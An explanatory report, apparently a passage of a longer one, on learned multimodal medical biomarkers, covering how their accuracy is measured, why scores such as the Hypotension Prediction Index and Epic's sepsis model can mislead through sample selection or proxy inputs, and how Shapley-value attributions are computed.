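# Physiological explanation of learned multimodal biomarkers, clinical trust and the approval of medical AI

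## What is a learned multimodal biomarker, and what would explain it physiologically?

A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body that indicates something about health, disease or the effect of a treatment. Examples are blood pressure and the blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks out of injured heart muscle. Over the past decade, researchers have trained machine-learning models to compute such indicators from several kinds of patient data at once, for example an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), blood results and vital signs. Some of these scores predict disease well, although nobody knows which process in the body raises or lowers them. Clinicians must then decide how much to rely on a score they cannot interpret, and regulators must decide what a manufacturer has to prove before selling it.

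### From a measured substance to a computed score

The usual definition of a biomarker in the United States comes from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). This glossary is maintained jointly by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. It describes a biomarker as a defined, measured characteristic that indicates normal biological processes, disease processes, or responses to an exposure or intervention. The characteristic may be a molecule, a feature of tissue, a finding on an image or a bodily function. Measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives are not biomarkers. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber ejects with each beat, is therefore a biomarker, but a questionnaire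 about breathlessness is not.

BEST sorts biomarkers by use into seven categories: susceptibility or risk, diagnostic, monitoring, prognostic, predictive, response and safety. One measurement can belong to several categories. For example, ejection fraction is diagnostic when used to distinguish subtypes of heart failure, and predictive when used to identify patients who will respond to a particular treatment.

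The working group also wants any biomarker's description to cover its identity, its measurement method and its "biologic plausibility", a short account of the pathway that connects it to the disease. The example entry is for KIM-1, a protein in urine. It gives the source, the laboratory test, the unit (picograms per millilitre) and, under plausibility, the observation that the level rises when a drug injures the kidney's tubules. This is a fairly modest standard, since the entry gives no molecular mechanism.

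Troponin is a named substance with a measurable concentration, and its pathway is short. When heart muscle cells are injured, their membranes fail and the protein escapes into the blood. A doctor who finds a high value in a patient without a heart attack knows to look for another cause of heart muscle injury, such as inflammation. A computed score gives the doctor no such starting point. It doesn't measure a substance, and its value is the output of a function whose parameters came from training data, so a retrained version of the model may give the same patient a different value. For a panel of several biomarkers, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks for a full description of every member. This is possible for a panel of proteins, but not for an ECG network that takes in tens of thousands of voltage readings, because no single reading has its own biological pathway.

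The digital biomarker lies between troponin and such a network. Vasudevan, Saha and colleagues at the FDA, in *Digital biomarkers* (2022), apply the BEST definition to a characteristic, or set of characteristics, that digital health technologies collect, and they allow one biomarker to draw on several devices. Other papers use the term loosely. Macias Alonso, Hirt and colleagues, in *Definitions of digital biomarkers* (2024), found 415 articles with the term in their title or abstract, of which 287 gave no definition and the other 128 gave 127 different ones.

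A learned multimodal biomarker is a biomarker whose value a trained model computes from two or more kinds of patient data. "Digital" refers only to how the data are collected, so a smartwatch's heart rate may be digital without being learned. Metwally, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers*, describe a typical example, in which a model uses wearable-device data and ordinary blood tests to estimate insulin resistance, a precursor of type 2 diabetes that is expensive to measure directly. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, points out that a risk score is a model's estimate and "is not automatically a biomarker". To count as one, it has to indicate some process in the body, and that process is often unknown.

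This report uses an ECG score for weak pumping, meaning a low ejection fraction, as its main example. The condition often causes no symptoms until heart failure is advanced, and doctors confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that doctors do not traditionally diagnose it from an ECG, so there is no textbook rule to check the score against. The basic form of the score uses only the ECG tracing. *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) describes a multimodal form that combines ECG measurements with data from the patient's health record and grades the weakness instead of only flagging it. Both forms measure the heart's condition indirectly, since they estimate ejection fraction, which is itself a biomarker.

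### How well a score performs

In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026), Ozek, Mohan and colleagues tested an ECG score for weak pumping of the heart on 4,092 patients from three US clinical sites that had contributed no training data. The score's AUROC was 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

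To act on a score, a clinic has to choose a threshold above which the result counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Ozek and colleagues report a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and AUROC summarises this trade-off across all possible thresholds.

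A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition, which neither figure gives. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the condition. Suppose a clinic uses a score with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity on 2,000 people, 5% of whom have weak pumping.

| | Weak pumping | Normal pumping | All |
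|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 85 | 285 | 370 |
| Negative result | 15 | 1,615 | 1,630 |
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 370 positive results are true, so the positive predictive value is about 23%. In general, this value equals sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). In a heart clinic where 30% of patients have weak pumping, the same test has a positive predictive value of about 71%. This is why Ngwu warns that using a referral hospital's threshold in primary care may produce too many false positives and use up echocardiography capacity there.

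The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are true, can be high even for a poor test when the condition is rare. Ozek and colleagues report 97.8%, but only 8.72% of their patients had serious weakness, so a test that called everyone negative would have scored 91.3%. Their figures also imply that about 29% of positive results were true. That may be acceptable for a first screen that sends people on to an ultrasound scan, but not for a diagnosis.

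A score is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition. Halving every patient's well-calibrated score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but would make the stated risks wrong. Some learned biomarkers are not presented as calibrated. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, built an index from wearable heart, brain, activity and speech measurements, and describe it as a ranking score, not a probability.

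BEST separates analytical validation (the test measures reliably), clinical validation (the result identifies or predicts what it should) and clinical utility (using it leads to better health outcomes or useful information). A biomarker can have all three while its mechanism stays unknown. However, the glossary requires "a clear mechanistic rationale" as well as clinical data for a validated surrogate endpoint, which is a biomarker used in a drug trial in place of patients' actual outcomes.

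### Combining several kinds of data

Suppose a 67-year-old woman's ECG shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and her blood contains a raised level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that heart muscle releases when it stretches. Weak pumping raises the level of this hormone, but so does atrial fibrillation on its own. The correct interpretation of her blood test therefore depends on her ECG.

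In early fusion, a developer joins the raw inputs. The ECG values, the hormone level and her age go into one long row of numbers, from which a single model computes a score. In intermediate fusion, the developer joins learned representations. One network condenses the ECG into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the blood results, and a third computes the score from both lists. In late fusion, the developer joins separate predictions. If an ECG model puts her risk at 0.30 and a blood model puts it at 0.60, averaging gives 0.45. The blood model had no access to her heart rhythm, so it could not discount the hormone level, and averaging cannot correct for this because it uses only the two predictions.

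Early fusion can also fail here, because a simple linear model gives the hormone the same weight whatever the rhythm, unless its developer adds a term for the combination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues tested a more flexible design on simulated patients. They added an attention mechanism, which lets each data type alter how the model treats the others. This raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.043 over a linear model when the outcome depended on interactions between data types, but by at most 0.011 when one underlying severity drove every measurement. Joint modelling therefore helps when the body's signals change one another's meaning, but simulated data cannot show how often that happens in patients.

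Sleep recordings provide some evidence. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted future disease from overnight recordings of brain, heart, muscle and breathing. Their model encoded the signals together, which they call early fusion although it resembles intermediate fusion. Late fusion, which averaged separate predictions from the same signals, achieved only 63% of the joint model's improvement over predictions from age, sex and body mass index at Stanford, and 38% at a second health system. The best single signal did better than this average at both sites, with the heart tracing achieving 69% at Stanford and chest movement 57% at the other site. Emmanuel Mignot, a sleep researcher who worked on the earlier SleepFM model, gave a possible reason in Scientific Frontline's *AI model predicts disease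 risk while you sleep* (2026). He said the contrast between channels was most informative, for instance when the brain looks asleep but the heart looks awake.

SleepFM-2 is a foundation model, a large model that learns general patterns from unlabelled recordings and that researchers then adapt to particular tasks by adding a small model. Such models typically learn by reconstructing hidden stretches of signal, or by matching heart, brain and breathing signals from the same night. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained the original SleepFM on 585,000 hours of sleep from about 65,000 people. From one night of sleep, it predicted 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is similar to AUROC, but measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients by who falls ill sooner. SleepFM-2 uses 282,511 nights and achieves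 a C-index of at least 0.75 for 188 conditions in two health systems. At Google, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of wearable-sensor data from five million people. *LingSante-Pulse* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single network that handles heart, brain, muscle and pulse signals in whatever combination a device records.

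The gains over simpler methods are uneven. SensorFM outperformed a model that used only demographic facts on 24 of 30 tasks. SleepFM-2's average C-index was 0.721 at Stanford and 0.706 at the second site, which had supplied no pretraining data. A model using 480 conventional sleep measurements plus age, sex and body mass index scored 0.710 and 0.677. Much of what SleepFM-2 predicts can therefore also be predicted from established measurements, though its advantage was larger at the second site.

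### Three questions inside the word "explanation"

James Zou, who helped lead the work on SleepFM, said of the reasons behind its predictions, "It doesn't explain that to us in English". Scientific Frontline reports that his group has developed techniques to find out what information the model uses. That is one kind of explanation, but a physiological explanation has to identify which state of the body the score tracks and the causal chain by which that state changes the score.

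There are some fairly good answers about which inputs move the weak-pumping score. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring that delays activation of the left side. It used a generative model to alter one patient's tracing step by step so that the score rose. As it rose, the upward R waves grew taller and the downward S waves that follow them grew shallower. This shows how the score depends on the tracing, but does not yet establish anything about the heart muscle.

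Measurements outside the model are needed to determine which bodily state the score tracks. The obvious candidate is ejection fraction, and regulators would call an association with it a valid clinical association. But the score may track something broader. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* tested ECG models on one tracing from each of 233,689 people. Five of the models targeted particular heart problems, including weak pumping. Each was associated with its own target, but about as strongly or more strongly with many other cardiovascular conditions. The patterns of association were also closely similar across models, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.99. A score labeled "weak pumping" may therefore behave more like a measure of heart disease in general.

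SleepFM-2 shows something similar on a larger scale. After Thapa and colleagues removed the effects of age, sex and body mass index, a single dimension accounted for about 56% of the variation in its predicted risks for 939 conditions. People with high values on that dimension had, among other things, weaker coordination between the front and back of the brain in one band of brain waves. This coordination is a physiological correlate, meaning a separately measured quantity that varies with a biomarker, whether or not it causes the biomarker to change. A correlate narrows down what a score might reflect but doesn't show how the score comes to reflect it.

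The causal chain is the hardest part to establish, because different chains can produce the same measurements. For example, a patient may have weak pumping and a broad QRS complex, the spike on the ECG that marks electrical activation of the main pumping chambers. An old heart attack may have left a scar that both weakens the beat and slows the electrical impulse. Or an electrical fault may have come first, making the two sides of the heart contract out of step and weakening the pumping. The ejection fraction and the inputs that moved the score are the same in both cases, but a pacemaker that restores the timing has much more to offer if the electrical fault came first. Researchers often infer a chain from correlations. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* linked scores for leaking heart valves to enlarged chambers on imaging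 and interpreted a longer QRS as a sign of early remodelling of the heart. This inference is reasonable, but correlation alone cannot exclude a different chain.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one patient's result. In *Explainable artificial intelligence identifies and localizes left ventricular scar in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, XplainScar, a model that detects scar in heart muscle, lists the features that contributed most to the result for each tracing. It identifies them with a credit-sharing rule from game theory that also underlies the popular method SHAP. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many patients. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) reports one for a model that detects weak pumping, and the most influential predictors include a partial block of the left bundle branch and a "normal ECG".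 The "normal ECG" predictor may accurately describe how the model works, but it doesn't correspond to a process in the heart.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. (BEST's "biologic plausibility" is a different concept, which concerns the link between a biomarker and a disease.) Ozek and colleagues found that their model's attention, the set of internal weights with which it combines parts of the tracing, fell consistently on the QRS complex and not on the P wave, which comes from the upper chambers. A cardiologist will find that plausible, since weak pumping is a problem of the lower chambers, but its faithfulness has to be tested separately. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues ran such a test on their own model by removing each data type in turn and comparing the loss in performance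 with the attention that data type had received. The rank correlation ranged from −0.32 to +0.32, so the weights did not indicate which data types the model relied on. Their model is tiny and combines different data types instead of parts of one tracing, so the result does not refute the attention maps from Ozek and colleagues. It does mean that a cardiologist's agreement with such a map is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

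## How can a biomarker predict well without measuring what it seems to measure?

A score can rank patients accurately for reasons that have little to do with the process it is named after. The model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the study data without reflecting the disease. The researchers' choice of data may also make an ordinary measurement look like a powerful predictor, as happened with the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial score for patients under anaesthesia. The index uses only the arterial pressure waveform, so it is not multimodal, but adding more signals would not have prevented the error.

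### An index that mostly repeated the blood pressure

Hypotension, or low blood pressure, is common during surgery. Patients with hypotension have more heart attacks, kidney injuries and deaths, although nobody has established that the low pressure causes them. Anaesthetists usually monitor the mean arterial pressure, and a common definition of hypotension is a mean below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. An alarm set at that level sounds only after the pressure has fallen, so a reliable warning several minutes earlier would be useful.

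Edwards Lifesciences, a US device company, developed the index to give such a warning, and the FDA has authorised it. Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in a 2018 paper. They computed 3,022 features of the arterial waveform and 2,603,125 combinations of features, and kept 23. A logistic regression turns these into a number from 0 to 100 by adding up the weighted features and converting the total into a probability. The monitor sounds an alert at 85. The team trained the model on records from 1,334 patients and tested it on 204 others, for whom it predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95.

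This result seems to mean that the shape of the pressure wave contains early signs of instability that a doctor cannot see in the average pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, doubted the result because, at some threshold on the published curve, the index detected more than 60% of coming events with a specificity of about 100%. Every alarm above that threshold would therefore have been right. Bleeding, the surgeon's handling of tissue and anaesthetic drugs can all lower a patient's pressure, and it is hard to see how an earlier waveform could reveal them with certainty.

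They traced the oddity to the rule for choosing samples. For an event, Hatib and colleagues took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the pressure fell below 65 mmHg for a minute. For a non-event, they took the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, in which every reading was above 75 mmHg. Event samples could therefore have any pressure, but because non-event samples were always above 75 mmHg, any sample below 75 had to be an event. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) describes a patient whom this rule leaves out, with a pressure of 70 mmHg now and 80 mmHg fifteen minutes later. An alarm for that patient would be false, but it could not be counted in the study.

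A simulation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that pressures five minutes before an event are normally distributed with mean 75 mmHg and standard deviation 8, and that pressures at other times are normally distributed with mean 85 and standard deviation 10. For one random reading from each group, the non-event pressure minus the pre-event pressure has mean 10 and standard deviation √(8² + 10²), or about 12.8. The AUROC of pressure alone is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(10/12.8) ≈ 0.78, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Now suppose we delete every non-event below 75 mmHg, about 16% of them, and leave the rest unchanged.

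| Pressure alone as the predictor | All non-events kept | Non-events below 75 mmHg deleted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity of an alarm at 75 mmHg | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity of an alarm at 75 mmHg | 84% | 100% |

The alarm catches the same half of the events in both columns. Its false alarms disappear only because the researcher deleted the patients who would have set them off. The distortion is even larger for an individual patient. If 10% of all samples precede an event, a patient at 72 mmHg has about a 23% chance of hypotension in the full data, but a 100% chance after the deletion.

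Wijeysundera and colleagues report that the AUROC of pressure rose from 0.75 to 0.93 in a similar simulation by Enevoldsen and Vistisen. In data from real patients, another group had predicted hypotension by extending a straight line through two successive pressure readings. The AUROC of this method rose from 0.69 to 0.88 when the group applied a matching restriction.

The rule inflated the test result and probably also made the model worse. Below 75 mmHg, pressure alone classified the training samples perfectly, so the remaining waveform features could only worsen the fit there. If the shape of the wave does carry early signs of instability, the training data did little to teach the model to use them in the range where a warning matters most. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not confirm this directly because the algorithm is proprietary, but they predicted that the index would be almost a one-to-one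 transformation of the current pressure.

Eight later validation studies had not settled the matter. Three used the same selection rule, and another three showed the same skewed curve without specifying how they had chosen non-events. Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias by taking readings before both events and non-events, and found an AUROC of 0.768, though with only 77 events. One study favoured the index over pressure, by 0.926 to 0.807, but Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain from its methods section why only the index's curve was skewed. Vistisen had co-written one of the papers that set out to validate the index. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in a later position paper in *CON*, discussed an erratum that had retracted the main conclusion of one validation study, and argued that the index needs revalidation or complete redevelopment.

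### The comparison with a plain pressure alarm

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, tested the Hypotension Prediction Index on 100 patients having non-cardiac surgery. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the index had an AUROC of 0.89, and current mean arterial pressure had an AUROC of 0.88. An alarm set to sound at pressures below 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for a pressure threshold of 72 mmHg, so about two in three alarms were false with either method. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and pressure in these patients.

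The index therefore correlates very strongly with a physiological variable, but that variable is the blood pressure already shown on the monitor. An anaesthetist who sees a pressure of 72 mmHg and an index of 88 may take them as two separate warnings, although the index adds almost nothing to the pressure reading.

The manufacturer's researchers replied in two conference abstracts. The first, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024), pooled 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. The AUROC five minutes ahead was 0.957 with the original selection method and 0.923 with all data points. This small drop is a fair answer to the complaint about selection in testing, but the abstract doesn't answer the complaint about added value because it reports no AUROC for pressure on the same data.

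The second abstract, *Assessing the statistical impact of mathematical coupling of continuous map data to predict hypotension* (Hatib, Jian and colleagues, 2024), argues that the AUROC of pressure itself is an artefact. Pressure has to pass through 70 and 67 mmHg on its way to 65, so any current value "predicts" a nearby future value. Heart rate, the volume of blood per beat and series of random numbers all predicted their own falls equally well. The argument is correct, but it also applies to the index, which has the same target, a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. If the index follows the current pressure almost perfectly, it benefits from the same coupling. The abstract also objects that hypotension is really a shortage of blood flow to organs, which a pressure threshold does not capture. That may be so, but Hatib and colleagues used that threshold to define the index's target.

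The monitor's pop-up alerts have a higher positive predictive value than simple pressure alarms, but mostly because of a waiting rule that filters out brief dips and could be added to any pressure alarm. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed recordings from 91 patients with 448 hypotensive events. The monitor shows a pop-up only when the index has stayed at 85 or more for 40 seconds. These pop-ups had a positive predictive value of 55.6%, against 20.5% to 32.1% for pressure alarms set between 70 and 75 mmHg. Without the 40-second wait, alerts from the index achieved only 30.6%. Requiring the pressure to stay below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds raised the pressure alarm's positive predictive value to 50.2%, with the same warning time.

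Rellum and colleagues still do not call the two methods interchangeable. They observed a range of pressures at any one value of the index, which might mean that the algorithm does respond to something else in the waveform. They also note that no prospective trial has tested the 40-second pressure alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, is the published protocol for a randomised trial that compares a pressure alarm with the index directly. A trial of the index in more than 900 patients found no reduction in kidney injury, but it tested whether the warnings improve outcomes, which is a separate question.

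The strongest evidence on what the index tracks seems to be Mulder and colleagues' finding of matching AUROCs and near-total agreement between the alarms. The false-alarm rates are less certain because a doctor who reacts to an alert may prevent the hypotension, and the study then counts a useful warning as a false one. Michard and colleagues allow for this by estimating that between one third and two thirds of the index's alerts are false.

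### Inputs that record a clinician's suspicion

The problem with the hypotension index came from how its samples were chosen. A model can also go wrong when one of its inputs records what a clinician already believes.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many US hospitals, released a sepsis score that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The first version used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect a serious infection, so a prescription predicts sepsis well but gives them no new information.

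Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic at 10:30. The score rises at 10:45. At 13:00 the patient's laboratory results show organ dysfunction, which completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the score with those criteria will count this as a correct warning more than two hours early, although the score rose only after the doctor had acted. The same orders can also appear in both the input and the label, because researchers who use the common Sepsis-3 definition infer a suspected infection from a culture and a course of antibiotics.

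*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version, with a total cohort of 922,754, and obtained an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The antibiotic input is one possible explanation. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also mention the outcome labels used for the first version and its poor transfer between hospitals. No study has measured how much each contributed to the shortfall.

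Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second 0.82 to 0.92. To check how far the second version was merely following staff who already suspected sepsis, they moved the cutoff for predictions from the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria to the first order for an antibiotic, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis). The AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

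The warning times changed more. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median warning came 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria but only 3.4 hours before the first of these orders. At Emory Healthcare, the figures were 1.9 and 1.4 hours. The second version therefore appears to respond to more than these three kinds of order, but a hospital that relies on the warning time before the criteria are met would overestimate how much time it gains.

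The result of such a check depends on which clinical order the researchers treat as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discarding predictions made after orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but discarding those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

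Sepsis scores can also suffer from the sampling problem that affected the hypotension index. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. It first followed the usual practice of reducing each stay to one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The choice of moment therefore depends on the outcome, as it did for the hypotension index, and the method doesn't count false alarms that occurred before the eight-hour window in patients who developed sepsis.

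This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. When Tuttle and colleagues took a score every hour and looked eight hours ahead, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The drop was much smaller in the four hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where scoring every prediction over a 12-hour horizon gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Those hospitals had adapted the model to their own patients, while the Boston study used Epic's general version, so 0.62 may be near the low end of what hospitals should expect.

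### Signatures of a hospital or a scanner

Medical images and signals contain traces of the equipment and hospital that produced them. A scanner leaves its own noise pattern, a hospital prints its own marker in the corner of an X-ray, and an ECG machine applies its own filter. These traces don't measure anything in the patient's body, but they become predictive of disease when a developer pools data from hospitals with different proportions of sick patients.

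An invented study has 1,000 patients from a specialist hospital, 40% of whom have a disease, and 1,000 from a community clinic, where 5% have it. A model detects only which site's scanner took each image, and gives the hospital's images the higher score. Its sensitivity is 89%, because 400 of the 450 sick patients come from the hospital, and its specificity is 61%, because 950 of the 1,550 healthy patients come from the clinic. A score with only two values has an AUROC equal to the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.75, which many papers would report as promising. Within either site the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

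A multimodal model has more ways to pick up such a trace, because each kind of data is collected with its own equipment and local habits. Missing data can also leave a trace. If only the specialist hospital measures a particular hormone, the model can use the presence of a result to identify where the patient was treated.

### Correlated traits in tissue images

Scanner marks have no connection to disease, but real biology can also mislead a model. Developers train models to predict a tumour's genetic changes from microscope images of thin, stained slices of its tissue. Such a model might detect a change that affects treatment without a genetic test. But genetic changes can occur together. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which results from faulty DNA repair and often gives the tissue a recognisable appearance.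 A model trained to detect BRAF mutations may therefore be detecting MSI instead.

*Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025) trained one model to predict several genetic markers together, to study which tissue patterns the markers share. Earlier work had mostly trained a separate model for each marker, which makes such overlap hard to see. The proportion of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% across the study's patient groups, which matters when comparing AUROCs.

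Suppose that 40% of tumours with MSI and 5% of other tumours have a BRAF mutation, and that a model detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information to predict BRAF mutations. Its AUROC for BRAF would be about 0.67 in a group where 7% of tumours have MSI and about 0.78 in a group where 35% do. The AUROC would be higher in the second group only because MSI is more common there. The model would also miss every BRAF mutation in tumours without MSI, and those patients might not be offered a drug that targets the mutation.

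Clinical facts can also serve as a stand-in. The 2023 study *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared its slide model with a trivial one that used only the patient's age and gender, the organ, and the side of the bowel where the tumour grew. The trivial model predicted NRAS and PIK3CA mutations about as well, and the study concluded that the methods of the time could not usefully predict these mutations from slides. Without the comparison, a reader might have taken the slide model's AUROCs, which were above 0.5, as evidence that the mutations leave a visible mark on the tissue.

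### Tests that expose these failures

The easiest test is to compare the score with a simple baseline on the same samples and labels. The baseline has to be one that a clinician would use. Hatib and colleagues compared their index with the recent change in pressure instead of the pressure itself. In Mulder and colleagues' patients, the index had an AUROC 0.23 higher than the change in pressure (0.66), but only 0.01 higher than the pressure shown on the monitor.

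Two scores with equal AUROCs may flag different patients, and using both could then help. A researcher should also report how often the alarms agree, or check whether adding the score to a model with the baseline alone improves it. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee better detection at a given specificity. *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (Chaari, Winski and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network that reads 20 seconds of the arterial waveform with a plain pressure threshold in 419 patients at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. The network had the higher AUROC, 0.64 against 0.62, but at a specificity of 80% it detected 39% of the events and the threshold detected 40%.

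Testing at outside hospitals exposes only errors that differ between sites, such as those from scanner marks and local ordering habits. It revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis score. It missed the problem with the hypotension index, which achieved its AUROC of 0.95 on outside patients, because Hatib and colleagues had selected those patients' samples by the same rule. Enevoldsen and Vistisen would rather have evaluators start from the alarm, check how often hypotension follows in the next 3 to 10 minutes, and then check how many hypotensive events had an alarm beforehand. That procedure includes every false alarm, even those in patients whose pressure stays near 70 mmHg.

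Results from outside hospitals are also easy to misread. Chaari and colleagues trained their network at Karolinska and at a hospital in Seoul, then tested each model at the other hospital. The Swedish model scored 0.68 on similar operations in Seoul, and the Korean model scored 0.63 in Sweden. The researchers concluded that the Swedish data, which contained more borderline pressures, had produced the more transferable model. Relative to locally trained models, however, the Korean model transferred better. It nearly matched the Swedish model's 0.64 in Sweden, while the Swedish model fell well short of the Korean model's 0.80 in Seoul. The Swedish patients were harder to classify because their average pressure before an event was only about 2 mmHg lower than at other times, compared with 11 to 12 mmHg in Seoul.

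To test that explanation, Chaari and colleagues resampled the data so that the gap in average pressure was about 5 mmHg in every group. The AUROCs, which had ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, converged to between 0.72 and 0.73. The apparent differences in the model's quality had therefore come mostly from differences in the patients' pressures. Even the remaining 0.72 partly reflects pressure, because a model can still gain something from a 5 mmHg gap alone.

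Stratifying by the suspected confounder, which means evaluating the model separately at each level of that confounder, goes further than resampling. In the scanner example, researchers would calculate the AUROC within each hospital, where the false signal disappears. They would test a BRAF model separately on tumours with and without MSI. For the hypotension index, they would compare patients at nearly the same pressure, for instance between 71 and 73 mmHg. Pressure alone then has an AUROC close to 0.5, so any performance above that must come from the rest of the waveform. The groups become small, which makes the estimates imprecise, and researchers can stratify only by a confounder that they have thought of and measured.

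## What do feature attributions show when several kinds of data are combined?

When researchers have no particular confounder in mind, they often use feature attribution, which divides a trained model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. Finzel (2025), in *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology*, reviewed 85 publications and found that most of the technical ones reused existing explanation methods. Dividing the credit is difficult for multimodal biomarkers because their inputs overlap. One illness can change heart rate, blood pressure and blood chemistry together, and there is no single correct way to divide credit for information that several inputs share.

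### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee popularised it for machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, with the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings. SHAP is the dominant method in research on anaesthesia, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, and the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis test that the FDA has authorised, uses it too. The Shapley value of input j is

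φⱼ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty group. The model has n inputs, and s of them are in S. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are available, so v(∅) is the baseline for a patient about whom nothing is known. The difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the change in expected output when j is added to S. The fraction, in which the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), weights this change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j when all the inputs are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average change from adding j over all possible orders, and the values of all the inputs add up to the model's output for the patient minus the baseline.

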